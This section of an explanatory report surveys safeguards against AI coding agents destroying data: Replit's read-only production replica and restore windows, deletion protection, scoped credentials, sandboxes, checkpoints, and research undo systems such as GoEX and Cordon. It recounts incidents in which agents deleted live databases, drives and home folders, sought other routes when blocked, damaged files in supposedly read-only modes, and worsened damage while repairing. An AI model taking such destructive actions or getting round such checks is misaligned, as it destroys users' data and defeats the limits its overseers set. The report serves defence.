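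### Separate databases and a planning mode

After Lemkin's loss, Masad announced separate databases and a planning mode, and Fortune reported that he also promised better rollback. As of November 2026, Replit's agent can change an app's development database but can only read the production one, through a read replica (a copy that accepts queries but no changes). The agent therefore can't change production data by ignoring an instruction.

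This would have saved Lemkin's records of 1,206 executives if he had kept them in a production database, because the agent could have emptied only the development copy. But he was still building the app, and he might well have kept his real contacts in the development database he was working with. The agent could then still have deleted them, and he would still have needed the rollback.

The agent can also still affect production indirectly. When the user publishes a new version, Replit applies the agent's structural changes from the development database to production, using `drizzle-kit`, the tool that probably emptied Lemkin's tables. Suppose the agent renames the table `contacts` to `people` in development. The tool detects that one table has disappeared and another has appeared, and prompts the user to confirm whether this is a rename. If the user doesn't confirm it, Replit drops the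 data in the old table. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a migrated copy of production, and waits for approval. These are good precautions, but the last step is an approval prompt that a non-programmer like Lemkin would have to answer.

Some users would rather not have two databases. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's user forum, one user called the separation "honestly a little annoying" during active development and asked how to go back. Another suggested entering the development database's address in the live app's settings. That would give the agent write access to live data again. A few forum posts can't show how many people do this, but users can remove the protection for convenience.

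A planning mode protects data only while the user is planning. Lemkin was having pages rewritten on 17 July 2025, so he would have had to turn it off. The harness also has to enforce the mode by withholding every tool that can write, including the shell, because instructing the model is not enough. Crane and the Cursor user of December 2025 both reported damage in Cursor's plan mode, which was supposed to be read-only. Withholding those tools would have stopped both agents.

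### What Replit can restore in production

Replit says the checkpoint rollback that saved Lemkin's data now restores only the project's files, the agent's memory and the development database. As recently as May 2026, Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* described restoring the development database as an option users had to select.

Replit keeps a continuous history of each production database, and users can restore the database to any second within a set window. The window is seven days by default. Users on any plan can shorten it to as little as six hours or turn the history off, and some plans allow 28 days. If Lemkin's agent had emptied a production database at 1:00 a.m., he could have restored it to 12:59 a.m.

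But a restore replaces the whole database, not just the missing table. Say a shop loses its customer table at 9:00 on Monday, takes 200 orders a day, and notices the loss at 9:00 on Wednesday. Restoring the database to 8:59 on Monday brings back the customers but removes the 400 orders placed since. Replit warns that after a restore, users can go back to an even earlier moment but can't go forward again. The owner should therefore export the new orders first, a step that someone who has just discovered a loss could easily forget.

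The length of the window also matters. An owner who picks six hours to save on storage and then sleeps for eight could wake up to a deletion that is already outside the window. Lengthening it then wouldn't help, because Replit can't recreate history it didn't keep. Daily backups, available on some paid plans, can fill that gap. Restoring one also replaces the current data, which Replit keeps, but the customer has to ask support to get it back.

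### Deletion protection, backups and restore tests

Grigorev began adding safeguards while he was still waiting for AWS. He turned on deletion protection in both AWS and his Terraform files, which makes AWS refuse to delete a database until someone switches the setting off. It would almost certainly have saved his database on 26 February, because the agent was deleting the live system by mistake and would have received an error.

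He notes that anyone can still remove the protection from the command line. An agent trying to finish a cleanup might do that, since Grigorev's agent and the PocketOS agent both looked for another route when the first one failed. The setting therefore protects data much better if the agent's credentials don't allow changing it. A person with separate credentials then has to remove the protection, and has a good reason to ask why.

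Grigorev's new backups are outside the Terraform project, so `terraform destroy` no longer deletes them along with the database. He also stores copies in S3, AWS's file storage, with versioning turned on, which keeps the earlier version of any file that someone deletes or replaces. But an agent with all of his permissions might still be able to delete the backups, because on the night of the incident the agent was also using AWS's command-line tool, which can delete things that Terraform doesn't manage.

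He had also assumed that his automated backups would be there when he needed them. Now a small program creates a new database from the latest backup at about 3 a.m. every night, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program tests the new database with a simple query, such as counting the rows in the `email` table. The system then stops the new database, so he pays only for its storage, and deletes the one from the night before.

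If this had been running in February, he would have had a working copy of the data, 21 hours old, that he could start at once. Such a copy would also have helped Crane, whose newest usable backup was three months old. However, the check can miss damaged data. If an agent deletes 90% of the rows in a table, the query still returns a number and the test passes. By the next morning, the damaged copy has replaced the good one. Comparing each count with the previous day's would catch this particular error with little extra work.

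Grigorev also moved Terraform's state file to S3, so he can no longer leave it behind when he changes laptops, which is what caused the duplicates. The move should also prevent the deletion, because Terraform would no longer read its state from whatever file the agent had unpacked into the working folder.

### Credentials limited by place and by operation

The PocketOS agent could delete the live volume because it found a token that covered the whole account. Abdelwahab now recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which gives an agent a fixed set of tools. The user logs in through the browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach. The tokens are short-lived and don't have to be stored on the user's disk, so a later agent can't find one in an unrelated file. An agent can still misuse any tool on the list, and one that finds an old account token can still call the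 API directly, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed list makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

Railway also lets administrators restrict an environment so that other team members can't see its settings or logs. An agent using a junior developer's access then can't read the production passwords stored there. Another feature, Guardrails, disables particular actions for everyone but administrators. When Abdelwahab wrote his post, Guardrails covered only two actions, both related to exposing services to the public internet, so it would not have prevented a deletion.

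Replit's read replica is the clearest example of limiting which operations an agent can perform, since the agent can query the live data but not change it. It protects only databases that Replit manages. If an app stores its data with another company and the project's secrets contain a password that allows changes, the agent may be able to use it.

Limits of this kind are hardest to apply when the task requires the dangerous permission. Grigorev wanted the agent to delete duplicate servers and databases in the same AWS account as the live ones. Any credential that let the agent do this would probably have let it delete the live ones too. Putting the new website in a separate AWS account would have kept the two sets apart. When he wrote his post, Grigorev was considering separate accounts for development and production.

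### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent's commands run. It is often a container, where a program can access only its own processes and the files made available to it (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Planarian*). If a developer makes only the project folder available, `rm -rf ~/` deletes the container's own home directory, which is usually almost empty.

That would have protected the photographer's D drive, the Cursor user's C drive and the Mac user's home directory, even if nobody had spotted a wrong path, provided the commands had run inside such an environment. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026), a review of 50 agent systems, describes a Gemini CLI user who clicked "allow always" to get a stuck installation moving and then watched the agent run `rm -rf` over the user's home folders. With a sandbox, that click would have exposed much less.

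Gupta had probably asked for the new folder to be next to the old one, outside the project. A sandbox would have refused or redirected the agent's commands, so his files wouldn't have ended up in the root of drive C. But he would have had to widen the sandbox to get the task done, and people who do that often enough will be tempted to leave it open.

A sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it or the systems it can reach over the network. The PocketOS agent needed only a token and an internet connection to delete data. Some tasks also can't be done in a sandbox. In 2024, Shlegeris wanted his agent to log in to another computer, and a sandbox on his laptop could not have restricted what the agent did there.

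### File checkpoints in coding agents

Several coding agents save copies of a project's files as they work so that the user can go back, but these copies may not cover every deletion. According to Anthropic, Claude Code captures the state of the code before each message from the user, but tracks only edits made with its own file-editing tools, not files that a shell command changes or deletes. Since its "accept edits" mode also allows `rm` inside the project without asking, a user can lose a file without seeing a prompt and be unable to restore it by rewinding. Anthropic tells users to keep using version control such as Git.

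Two other agents do at least partly cover shell commands. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of how agents resume after a rollback, compares their designs.

| Agent | When it saves the files | After a shell command deletes project files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before each message from the user, for edits by its own tools | The user can't rewind the deletion |
| Cline | After each file change and each terminal command, by default | The user can return to the previous save |
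| Hermes | Before file edits and recognised destructive commands, once the user turns this on | The user can go back if Hermes recognised the command |

Like any list of dangerous commands, the one in Hermes can miss a script with a harmless name. Cline's approach doesn't depend on recognising commands. Both save only the project's files, so neither would have restored an emptied drive or home directory.

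Checkpoints also fail in ways that users discover only when they need them. Hapuarachchi describes a user of the agent Aider who lost their own uncommitted work when undoing a bad edit, and a user of Kilo Code whose "revert" undid the main agent's edits but not those of the sub-agents it had started to help. Claude Code's checkpoints don't undo sub-agents' edits either. Claude Code also keeps file snapshots for only the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes a session's snapshots after about 30 days.

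Hapuarachchi found 128 public reports of people using a recovery feature in real work. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, while 10 were unclear. Rollback, which includes the undo functions above, fully recovered the work in one of 15 reports. These figures probably make the features look much worse than they are, because for 98 of the reports the only evidence was GitHub issues, which people mostly write when something has gone wrong. Language models also did the initial sorting, but Hapuarachchi then checked every label. The reports do show that undo features don't always recover everything.

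### Research on undoing an agent's actions

Researchers proposed undo for agents before any of the well-known deletions. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will produce it, so the agent should act first and the person should check afterwards. That is safe only if the person can reverse the action or the possible damage is limited, so the software offered an undo for each action where possible and restricted the agent's access where it wasn't.

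GoEX has two ways of undoing a database change. It can hold the change in an open transaction, a group of operations that the database can still discard, until the user confirms it. This guarantees that the change can be undone, but other users may have to wait. Or it can ask the language model for a second command that reverses the change, test both commands on a small imitation of the database, and then make the change immediately. This is faster for other users, but the reversal isn't guaranteed to work. For web services, Patil and colleagues accept that the model may get a new reversal wrong once, after which the software records that it doesn't work. If an agent deleted a company's only database, one failed reversal could make the loss permanent.

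GoEX limits damage by keeping the user's keys in a local vault and releasing a key only when the request names its service. Under that rule, a request to fix a login problem in staging would not have released PocketOS's Railway token unless it mentioned Railway. Patil and colleagues, who built GoEX, also suggest saving a local copy of each email before deleting it, which would have removed most of the danger from Yue's runaway inbox cleanup in February 2026. They didn't measure how often GoEX recovered from a mistake.

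Later systems come with measurements, though the tests are small.

Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, built a program that blocks some destructive commands and copies the project folder before any other command that might change it. The program restores the copy if the command fails and deletes it if the command succeeds. This helps when an installation fails, but most of the deletions in this report came from commands that succeeded. After a successful `rm -rf` on the wrong folder, the program would have deleted the only copy that could have helped recover the files.

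*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays the effects of an agent's actions until the task is complete. It keeps changes to local files in a shadow copy and actions that affect the outside world in an outbox, then checks everything together and either releases it or discards it. In 45 workflows that the researchers chose because they were risky, an ordinary agent carried out a forbidden action every time. Existing defences stopped it in 14 workflows, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. *Atomix* (2026) also holds back emails and other irreversible actions.

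An outbox would have held Crane's deletion request for review, however fast the agent had sent it. But the check at the end can apply only the rules and facts it has, so the system could have released the request if nothing in the session showed that the volume was live. Delay is also awkward when the agent's next step depends on the server's response, which the agent can't see while the request is waiting.

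Planarian, a system by Guo and colleagues, saves copies of a sandbox's files and running programs. It also sits between the agent and a remote database, and stores the original values of the affected rows before each change. If the agent deletes 50 bookings, Planarian can insert those rows again. It rejects any request that it doesn't know how to reverse.

| System | What the researchers tested | Recovery | Effect on time |
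|---|---|---|---|
| GoEX, 2024 | No measured test of recovery | Not measured | Not measured |
| Yan's prototype, 2025 | 20 failed commands in a 250 MB project | 20 of 20 | 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69 for an installation |
| Cordon, 2026 | Five planned rollbacks | 15 of 15 checks passed; a rollback typically took about 4 milliseconds | Tasks took 25–28% less time, not counting waits for approval |
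| Planarian, 2026 | 75 recorded administration, software and database tasks | No rate given | 1–3% more |

Yan reports 14.5% extra time, but the two times in the table differ by 39%. Even so, the overhead is low, and a developer who saves hours by using an agent would hardly notice 3%.

The recovery figures are less informative, because the researchers decided in advance what would go wrong and when to roll back. Planarian's method also assumes that nobody else is changing the part of the database that the agent works on. In a live booking system, customers keep making and cancelling reservations, so restoring old values could overwrite their changes. Planarian's database protection is a prototype for one type of connection, and an agent that sent its own request with `curl` would bypass it unless the sandbox blocked the network.

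There is also little sign that such systems have reached users. Hapuarachchi found no public report of anyone using 11 of the 12 research systems in real work. None of the 38 agents and platforms in practical use could reverse an agent's actions in an outside service. They try to prevent such actions with prompts and sandboxes, and can restore only their own files and records.

### Actions without an undo

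Some actions cannot be reversed. A sent email stays in the recipient's inbox once the sender's short recall period has passed. A company can refund a payment, but the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. Researchers call a refund a compensating action, because it makes up for the first action without erasing it. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, undoing effects like these is the rarest form of rollback. The useful safeguards for such actions are those applied beforehand, such as an outbox or a credential that can read email but not send it.

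Leaving the repair to the agent can make things worse. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) studied agents that wrote code for simulated apps, such as a program to add an item to a basket, create an address and place an order. When a program failed after some of its changes had taken effect, the agent rewrote it and issued the same changes again in 70.6% of cases. Abdelwahab had noticed the same tendency, and in December 2025 the Cursor user's agent kept adding to the damage it was supposed to be repairing. A person who discovers a deletion should therefore probably stop the agent before starting recovery.

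An undo period also helps only if someone notices the loss before it ends. Grigorev and Crane noticed quickly because their customers' websites or bookings had stopped working. If an agent deletes an archive of old invoices, nothing breaks, and the owner may not look for them until the accounts are due, long after 48 hours or even 28 days have passed. A provider could improve the owner's chance of noticing in time by sending an email as soon as the undo period starts, as long as the agent doesn't also manage the inbox.
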